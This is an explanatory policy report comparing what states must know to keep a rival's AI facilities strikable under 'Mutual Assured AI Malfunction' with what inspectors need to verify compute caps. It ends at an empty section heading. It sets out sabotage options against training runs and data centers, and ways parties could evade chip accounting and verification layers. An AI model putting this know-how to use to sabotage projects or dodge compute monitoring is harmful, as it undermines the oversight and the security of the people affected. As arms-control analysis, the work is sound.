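# The Information Needed to Keep a Rival's AI Strikable and to Confirm AI Compute Caps

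## What are the two arrangements, and why compare what they need to know?

Strategists and arms-control researchers have proposed two ways for rival states to restrain each other's work on artificial intelligence (AI). In the first, each state maintains strike-readiness, the ability to disable the other's AI facilities by cyber or physical attack before a project it fears is completed. In the second, both states accept a compute cap, which limits the AI chips a party may hold or the computation it may use for one training run. The parties, or an inspectorate working for them, must then confirm that everyone is keeping to the limit, a process called cap verification.

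Both arrangements require a state to know a good deal about its rival's computers. A state cannot disable a facility it has not found, and it has little reason to respect a limit if it cannot tell whether its rival does. The information needed for each overlaps, because both concern the same chips in the same buildings, but it is not identical. Information that shows an inspector a state is complying may also help a rival plan an attack.

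### Chips, data centers and training runs

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. A mixed stock of chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same computing speed. Developers keep thousands of chips together in data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between the machines.

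A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The model begins as a huge array of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. For weeks or months, chips process data, measure the model's errors and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights. The result is a file. Anyone who copies it can run the model on other chips, so an attacker who destroys a data center after the run ends may destroy little that matters.

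The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP, and the total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

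The multiplication also explains why large projects are hard to hide. Reaching a large total in a reasonable time takes a great many chips, usually close together, that draw power and give off heat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that few companies can make the chips for the most advanced models, and that most AI computing power sits in large data centers. They write that satellites would easily observe a crash program if the United States gathered its chips into a desert compound. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the hardware costs billions of dollars and that the buildings are too large and hot to bury easily. These traces show that a big facility exists but reveal much less about what its chips are computing. They would also fade if AI development came to need fewer chips or less concentration, a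 possibility that Hendrycks and colleagues place in the far future.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known case for strike-readiness is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which three people put forward in March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled it might develop new weapons fast enough to dominate every other state, including nuclear powers, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They argue that a rival has reason to fear both outcomes and will sabotage the project before either can happen. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

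They most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next. They propose it as a red line, the action by a rival that would trigger the threatened response, though critics doubt that it would work as one.

The threat comes in grades. The example escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues draw runs from spying to something close to war:

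1. Espionage: intelligence agencies read developers' workplace messages, break into employees' devices and watch facilities.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers steal weights, corrupt training data, or make chips fail more often than they should, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattack: the attacker deletes code, or disables a data center's cooling or the power plant that feeds it.
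4. Physical attack on data centers or their power plants, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities: attacks on many data centers at once, or threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

They would like states to stay on the lower rungs of escalation, so they recommend a larger stock of cyberattacks. Because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. Their precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to damage Iran's uranium enrichment program without anybody noticing.

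A standing threat to wreck a rival's most expensive computers could start a war as easily as prevent one, so much of the proposal is about keeping the threat stable. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to spell out the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a larger assault. They also want states to build large data centers away from cities and agree not to fortify them. They model this agreement on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Fortification would be slow and expensive anyway. They estimate that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would push the total cost of a leading project to several hundred billion dollars.

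Transparency is the measure most directly concerned with information. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that can credibly threaten sabotage can demand inspections, and then need not rely on spies alone to decide whether an attack is justified. Inspections would also help it spare data centers that only run consumer services. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a facility's code on site and report only whether it complies, though they call this idea speculative.

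A state would adopt all of this only if it feared an unrestrained race more than it feared leaving its most valuable computers easy to find and break.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return, but MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state disrupts a rival's project when it perceives an imminent threat, and they compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who did the damage, since the prospect of sabotage is a deterrent regardless of who would carry it out.

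The difference changes what a state has to know. A government that retaliates responds to something that has already happened, and its targets can be cities, which don't move. To preempt, a government has to act on a forecast about a project inside someone else's buildings, judging how far along the project is and whether it is dangerous at all before the evidence is complete.

The penalty under MAIM may also be too small to deter a state. Nuclear retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities, while sabotage under MAIM would deprive the victim of an AI project. Iskander Rehman of the research organization RAND and colleagues have objected that a state would lose about as much by giving the project up voluntarily. On that view, it may as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state bent on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal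 its intentions. Their answer supports MAIM as a way to slow states that it fails to deter, although they also doubt that any state would press on against a clear and rising threat. They hope that MAIM can hold for some years, until states move to an arrangement they can verify.

### Compute caps

Under a compute cap, states agree to a limit on AI compute and remain free to do what they like below it. This makes a cap milder than a moratorium, which would stop development altogether.

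A compute cap can limit either holdings or training. A limit on holdings restricts how many AI chips a party may own. Negotiators would probably write it in H100-equivalents, because a plain count of chips would let a party replace old chips with much faster ones and still comply. A limit on training restricts the FLOP a party may use in any single run, however many chips it owns.

The formula for total FLOP shows that a limit on chip holdings still allows a large total to build up slowly, while a limit on training can be broken quickly by a party with many chips. Suppose a treaty limits holdings to 10,000 H100-equivalents and says nothing about training. A developer could let the run in the earlier example continue for a year instead of 100 days and finish with a total more than three times as large. Suppose instead that a treaty limits each run to 10²⁵ FLOP and says nothing about holdings.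 A party with 100,000 H100s could reach 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days, with no new hardware. The two limits also require different evidence, because counting every chip in a building does not reveal what the chips did last month. A treaty could combine both limits, and the methods for checking either are a separate subject.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Their objection is to unverified promises, and they include verification among the measures they propose for MAIM itself. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and treat the threat of sabotage as what could bring wary rivals to accept inspection. If they are right, strike-readiness may be an earlier stage and compute caps a later stage of the same relationship, so it matters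 a great deal whether what a state learns in the first stage is useful in the second.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than either arrangement would require. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place within the two countries' trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

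At a summit in Washington in late September, the two sides formally established the dialogue and agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both capitals' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The Trump administration uses that phrase for AI in general, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI broadly, not superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues use the word. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the new working groups.

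Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*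 (2026).

None of these steps limits the chips that either country may hold or the size of its training runs, and no compute cap appears to be under negotiation. The United States does restrict China's computing power through export controls, which it tightened in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, including for chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. But it imposes these controls unilaterally, and they don't limit American chips or give either country a right to inspect.

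Strike-readiness has no more official standing in public than compute caps do. In August 2026 CNAS was still recommending that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. This is weak evidence about secret preparations. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on data centers, because such work is routine for them.

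### The two lists

In outline, a state that relies on strike-readiness and a state that relies on a cap need the following.

| Arrangement | Item | What a state must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Strike-readiness | Location | Where the project's chips, power and cooling are |
| Strike-readiness | Hardness | How well the facility would withstand physical attack |
| Strike-readiness | Timing | How close the project is to completion |
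| Compute cap | Chip counts | How many AI chips each party holds |
| Compute cap | Usage records | What the chips computed, and for how long |
| Compute cap | Thresholds | Which number of chips or FLOP counts as a breach |

Location also matters for a cap, since inspectors have to find chips to count them. Hardness has no obvious role in verifying a cap. Four questions remain open for comparing the arrangements: how much error each can tolerate, how complete its information must be, how quickly that information must arrive, and who holds it and may show it to whom.

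## What must a state know to keep a rival's AI within reach of attack?

A state that wants to be able to disable a rival's AI project must know where the rival's AI facilities are, which of them house the project, how well they would withstand an attack and how far the project has advanced. If it attacks, it must also find out whether the project has stopped. Satellites can supply some of this information, but some may be impossible to learn from outside, and much of the argument over whether MAIM could work is about the information that may be out of reach.

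### Where the facilities are

A state cannot threaten a building without knowing where it is, but it may still have other leverage. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which doesn't require knowing where the finished chips end up.

The location of a large facility is the easiest information to get. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), and the sites that train leading models can be far larger. The first plans for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) covered ten square miles. Most data centers are above ground, and none can be moved when threatened.

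Two wars in 2026 showed how exposed data centers are. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged two data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the attacks damaged the structures, interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had picked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

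In October Ukraine struck Yandex, the internet company sometimes called Russia's Google. Drones hit a data center in Sasovo on the night of October 7, another in Kaluga on October 9 and a third in Vladimir that weekend, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). The attacks shut down two of Yandex's six data centers and knocked out several modules at Kaluga, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. By October 23 drones had also hit a center belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

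These were ordinary commercial sites, and both attackers were already at war. The attacks are good evidence that a known data center is easy to damage, but no evidence that a state could find a site its rival meant to hide, or that threatening such an attack would have deterred anyone.

### Which of them house the feared project

A state can find a big data center without knowing what it is for. Nuclear programs are easier to identify. A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world have.

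A state that can't tell a feared AI project from an ordinary one must either threaten every large data center or accept that it may hit the wrong one. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex's data centers show what the first choice would mean for the public. The sites it hit housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, which the company uses partly to train AI models, but Martin notes that two of them also hosted everyday cloud services. Meduza reports that some users of Yandex's payment service lost access to all their money, and one wrote that they had none for food. It also reports that people with diabetes had trouble with services that monitor their blood sugar, and that customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis.

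Ukraine was retaliating in kind, so disruption may have been much of its aim. A state that practices MAIM would want to avoid such disruption, if only because a rival might mistake an attack on payments and medical services for the start of a wider war.

AI development is getting harder to distinguish from ordinary business from the outside. Training used to dominate spending on AI computing, according to Brookings, but running finished models and ongoing research appear to take a growing share. An intelligence recursion would consist largely of running models, with thousands of copies of an AI proposing experiments and writing code. In satellite images or electricity readings, those copies might look much like a popular chatbot service. The activity that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter may therefore be among the hardest to identify.

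Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a hypothetical state that wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To uphold deterrence, the state considers firing missiles at the data center, which risks nuclear escalation.

To avoid this, a state needs information from inside the rival's organization, through spies or inspectors. Spies may be enough for now. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, which leaves their information open to a well-resourced government. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to rise with the stakes, and think leading projects may use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. A state could then lose access to information about a project just as the project becomes more worrying.

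### How hard the facilities are

A state must know how hardened a site is to judge whether it could carry out a threat of physical attack. Otherwise, it might threaten to destroy a site that its weapons can't reach, and a rival that knew this would ignore the threat. Hardness matters much less for sabotage by software or insiders, since burying a site under rock doesn't stop either.

Ordinary data centers are vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and the 2026 attacks showed that much cheaper weapons can be enough. Owners can reinforce buildings or buy air defenses, but Brookings judges that these measures are costly and may not reliably protect a site against sustained swarms of cheap drones or damage to its external power supply.

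Building underground is the more serious possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their multiplier of three to five for underground construction amounts to several additional years, but they give no worked example. They also say that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling the smaller installations already there, and that a developer who later needed ten times as many chips could hardly refit the site.

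Known underground facilities are roughly consistent with this estimate. If an ordinary data center takes one to two years to build, the multiplier implies three to ten years for an underground one. The United States took about five years to build its command center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado in the 1960s. Iran took at least four years from starting construction to first enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom. Both projects fall in the lower half of the range, but they probably understate the difficulty because neither had to remove anything like the heat of a leading AI cluster, which can draw power on the scale of gigawatts. A builder can save time by starting with an existing cavity, as Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter did with a former olivine mine. The multiplier is therefore plausible for a huge new excavation but looks too high for a smaller cluster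 in an existing cavern.

How well a site is hardened against attack is one of the easier things for a spying state to track. Hardness changes slowly, so an assessment can stay useful for months or years. Digging is also visible. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's underground site at Fordow in 2009, more than two years before it began to enrich uranium.

A second reason to assess hardness accurately is that mere rumors of fortification could make a state fear that its rival is preparing a bid for dominance, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. Good information about what is underground can therefore calm a government as well as alarm it.

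### How far the project has advanced

A state that attacks too early may destroy something harmless. If it attacks too late, the developer may already have copied the finished weights to other sites. The state therefore needs an estimate of the project's progress and some idea of how much progress would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose fully automated AI research as a red line, but critics doubt that anyone outside the project could see a rival cross it.

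In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that a red line works only if the rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the threatening state can monitor it, and it can be communicated clearly. Automated research is hard to monitor because it arrives gradually. Each new model speeds up human researchers a little more than the last, so there may be no particular day when the line is crossed, and a rival can keep each step too small to justify an attack.

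A developer can get closer to automated research without aiming at it, because a company that builds a better programming model will probably also have built a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they keep extending a model's abilities after training ends. A foreign government has to make the same predictions from a distance, partly by interpreting what it overhears those developers say.

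Abecassis also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat depends on a red line that the state can monitor, and the state may need inspections to monitor it. A state could avoid this problem by threatening assets unconnected with dangerous AI, but Abecassis considers such blackmail unprecedented and expects states to resist it. The plan is less circular than he suggests, because espionage could provide enough evidence for a first, limited threat. The plan would then depend on how much evidence espionage could provide.

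Jason Ross Arnold is pessimistic about whether a state can track a rival's AI progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he raises four problems. The most basic is that the things a state can count, such as chips and data centers, are poor proxies for progress. New algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, and photographs can't show them.

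His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it for considerably less money and with less infrastructure than leading American models required, and it surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Judging by chips can also lead analysts to overestimate a rival. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service.

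R1 is good evidence that counting a rival's chips can give a wrong estimate of its AI progress. It is weaker evidence that a country could win a decisive lead with few chips, since DeepSeek had caught up with the leaders, not passed them. The worry is stronger over the longer term. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and hardware do not depend on gathering chips in one place. As these gains accumulate and developers learn to spread training over many sites, big data centers will eventually stop being necessary to go beyond today's frontier. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI progress but probably not halt it permanently.

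Arnold raises two more problems: a breakthrough might happen too quickly for spies to report it in time, and the work is spread across many laboratories, some with several sites. He counts at least a dozen developers of advanced models in the United States alone. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American labs are more open and poorly secured, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on counterintelligence. Those Chinese firms do tend to publish their models, which helps American analysts somewhat.

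Finally, espionage can itself cause a crisis. Information about a rival's progress may also help the spying state catch up, so the victim cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress. If the spying state discovers the deception, it will trust the next reassuring report even less.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both critics that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, since it would clearly warrant disruption, and that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable." But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat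 to attack when a rival reaches "AGI" would mean too little to shape anyone's behavior.

They reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM improves matters by adding agreed escalation steps and transparency measures to a situation in which frightened states might attack anyway.

The reply about ambiguity is persuasive as it applies to the rival, who may hold back because it doesn't know exactly where the line is. It is less useful to the government that has to decide whether to act. If a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, everybody would know that something had happened, and people would disagree only about how serious it was. An intelligence recursion might produce nothing that outsiders notice for some time. The grid example therefore addresses the problem of a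 vague threshold, but not the problem of an event that outsiders may not notice.

These problems probably do arise in any AI race, which counts against critics who cite them as a reason to prefer an unrestrained one. But a state must still know the same things. A government that is only racing may spend too much or too little if it misjudges its rival. Under MAIM, it has to use the same estimate of its rival to decide whether to commit sabotage.

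So the reply removes the need for an exact threshold fixed in advance, but a state still needs evidence that a particular project is doing the feared kind of work, and a rough idea of how close it is to succeeding. The escalation ladder eases the need for evidence somewhat, because a government can respond to weak evidence with a warning or a minor disruption and keep physical attack for a stronger case. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival can learn from early escalations that it has crossed a line. But the rival must first realize that somebody has attacked it, which the most covert sabotage is designed to prevent.

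Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily. Arnold's objection applies here, since a line based on chips would also cover projects that threaten nobody. Abecassis accepts this because he wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI development altogether. A state that wants to stop only the dangerous projects would need more specific signs, which are mostly hidden.

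### Whether the attack worked

After an attack, a government has to decide whether to strike again, negotiate or stand down. If it can't tell whether the rival's AI project has stopped, it may repeat an attack that already succeeded, or stand down while the project continues elsewhere.

Yandex's recovery shows that an observer who judges damage by whether public services are running can badly underestimate it. On October 11, the day of the third strike, the company announced that search, maps, taxis and mail were returning, though some functions remained unavailable, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). Repairs to the buildings would reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*, and by October 23 experts had told Euronews that restoration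 could take months or years.

Observers could not tell from the taxis or the buildings what had happened to Yandex's AI. On October 12, after days of front-page news about the strikes, Meduza still described the fate of the three supercomputers as uncertain. If they were destroyed, Russia would struggle to replace them, because they run on American-designed Nvidia A100 chips that it cannot easily buy. For this reason, Martin expects a setback for Russian AI but little effect on the global race, in which Russia is years behind.

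The AWS attacks bear on a separate question, whether data survives a strike. In September, half a year after the strikes, AWS concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged facilities. Most customers were working again by then, Martin reports, because they had backups or could copy data that remained accessible. An AI developer with a recent copy of its weights at another site would lose computing power and time, but it could likewise resume from that copy once it found enough chips. An attacker therefore needs to know about copies and spare chips, which photographs of the damaged building would not show.

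Abecassis expects most sabotage to cause only delay. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. He notes that even Stuxnet likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing at a slower pace. He admits that this is a limited sample, and exercises mostly reflect what their players and designers believe. If he is right, a state would have to check the last item on the list repeatedly after an attack to measure how much time it had gained.

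The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 suggest that even a state with excellent intelligence can struggle to judge how far an attack has set back a rival's program. After American bombers struck the Fordow enrichment plant and two other nuclear sites, a preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by months, while the director of the CIA said that rebuilding key facilities would take years.

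### Preparing to collect the information

The August 2026 CNAS study gives the most concrete recent advice to a government on these needs, recommending that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. Tracking both partly answers Arnold, because performance can reveal algorithmic advances that a chip count would miss. But outsiders can test only models they can access, and a state in a race might keep its best one to itself. The study acknowledges that AGI's emergence might be neither discrete nor observable, in which case policymakers could not be sure which phase of the competition they were in.

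The intervention exercise that CNAS wants Washington to run would at least show which facts officials ask for first. Similar exercises have been held at RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants faced an AGI crisis and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study, went further at an online event a week after it appeared. He said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, such as espionage and military strikes on data centers. He said officials would have to start from the nature of the technology, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons.

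What a state needs to know would depend on the measure it is considering. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the study also considers sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. If so, a government might settle for weaker evidence before a cyberattack than before an air strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, doubts that any evidence of this kind could justify an air strike. He called it reckless to bomb Chinese data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future, because that could start a war between two nuclear powers.

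## What must be known to confirm a compute cap?

An inspector confirming a compute cap has to account for nearly all of a party's AI chips, since any large group of them could be used to break the limit. This is a bigger job than finding the one rival AI project that a state is preparing to attack, but the inspector has the inspected party's agreement to help, which a spy can't count on.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four subgoals. It covers only AI work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller uses would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even home computers.

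### Four things to establish

Each party first declares, in confidence, which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has used them for. Inspectors then have to establish that:

1. The party has reported its declared uses accurately. If a company reports that it trained a model with certain code and data, it really did.
2. The declared uses have the required properties. Under a limit on training, the main one is that each run's total FLOP stays below the limit.
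3. The known clusters have no undeclared uses.
4. The party has no undeclared clusters.

If all four subgoals are met, the party cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, because every large computation has been declared and complies. A party that wants to cheat will target the subgoal where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so the scheme is about as reliable as its weakest check. Better sensors in known data centers, for example, do not help find a hidden one. Baker and colleagues note that a party could combine a small violation on known chips with another on hidden chips, so they suggest setting the limit for each check at about half the overall limit.

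A limit on holdings mostly needs the fourth subgoal and an honest count at the known sites. A limit on training needs all four.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that could in principle meet all four subgoals by itself, so that one layer can fail without bringing down the scheme. Three of the layers are technical:

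| Layer | Accurate declarations | Required properties | No undeclared uses | No undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips sign a record of each computation | Chips run the inspectors' tests securely | The owner cannot delete or skip a record | Chips refuse prohibited work |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic matches the declared work | Separate, trusted chips run the tests | No traffic is left unexplained | Inspectors track chips from the factory, or locked servers refuse prohibited work |
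| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Inspectors re-run samples of the declared work | Separate, trusted chips run the tests | Compute accounting leaves no large remainder | The same methods as for network taps |

The first layer would give the clearest view of a computation, but it depends on chips that monitor themselves while their owner has physical control of them. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading hardware companies. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them for security alone. But they are less precise because they observe a chip only from outside, and the most thorough taps would require companies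 to redesign the hardware around the chip.

The remaining three layers are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, and each uses one method for all four subgoals. An engineer might know that a declaration is false, and a construction worker might know about an undeclared building. Large projects involve many such people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors secure, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone as an informer.

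These human methods need little new technology, so they could start first. Nobody knows how well they would work against a government that confined a secret project to a few loyal and closely watched people. Automation makes such a project easier to staff, though people would still have to build and maintain the data center.

### Counting the chips

A chip count works like a stocktake. For each country, the books should balance:

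chips held = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips destroyed

Inspectors compare the total with the chips they find in declared data centers. If they find fewer, some chips have gone somewhere unknown.

**Production records.** A count of AI chips starts at the few factories that can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for the nonprofit MIRI. It reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Only one company, ASML, makes a machine that the most advanced plants need. China is building its own supply chain, so a count would have to cover Chinese plants too. Under the draft, monitors follow each new chip from fabrication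 until it is installed in a declared cluster, and a plant that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

To count chips already in use, inspectors would have to work backward from the sales records of chipmakers and of server companies such as Dell and Lenovo. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programs bought their chips through channels that left a trace. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests also checking customs data for imports of advanced chips that far exceed what a region's declared sites need, though a country could evade this check by making chips at home or using old ones. The records have large gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, a range too wide for a reliable count.

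For the first declaration, the draft gives each party 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and interconnections, plus serial numbers where available, and parties update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, aiming to monitor those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. Reaching the smallest would take about two years. Since relatively few sites house most of the world's AI chips, the early stages would cover most of the computing power.

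**Inspection.** Inspectors then visit the declared sites, count chips and match serial numbers against the register. They can check a random sample, whose size depends on how much error the parties will accept.

**Continued monitoring.** A correct count soon goes out of date if chips can leave the building unobserved. Cameras cover the racks and exits, and the draft requires 14 days' notice and prior approval before a party moves chips. Broken chips stay in the count until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed, because a party could otherwise report working chips as broken and install them elsewhere.

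*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, recommends tracking chips in this way rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. There are tens of thousands of data centers, most of them unrelated to AI, and a developer may be able to split one training run across several.

### From chips to training runs

A chip count also puts a ceiling on how much a party could have computed. The convenient unit is the chip-day, one chip working for one day. An H100 that achieves 40% of its top speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day:

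10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with 29,000 H100s, or in 29 days with 100,000. Even the low estimate of smuggled H100s would be enough to finish such a run within a month, if someone could get them all to work together.

The figure depends heavily on utilization, the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It also depends on the type of chip and the number format:

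| Chip, number format and utilization | FLOP per chip per day | Chip-days for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 30% | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.9 million |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 million |
| H100, 16-bit, 50% | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 million |
| H100, 8-bit, 50% | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 million |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 million |

The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip that performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format. Eight of them count as about 18 H100-equivalents, above the draft's limit of 16. The 8-bit row shows that an H100 works about twice as fast if it stores numbers less precisely. The draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a developer cannot halve its reported total by changing the format.

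A chip count doesn't show utilization or number format, which together change how fast the same H100s can complete a run by a factor of more than three. An inspector who wants to know whether a party could have carried out a prohibited run has to assume a speed near the fastest possible. To determine whether the party did carry one out, the inspector needs to know how it used its chips.

### Compute accounting

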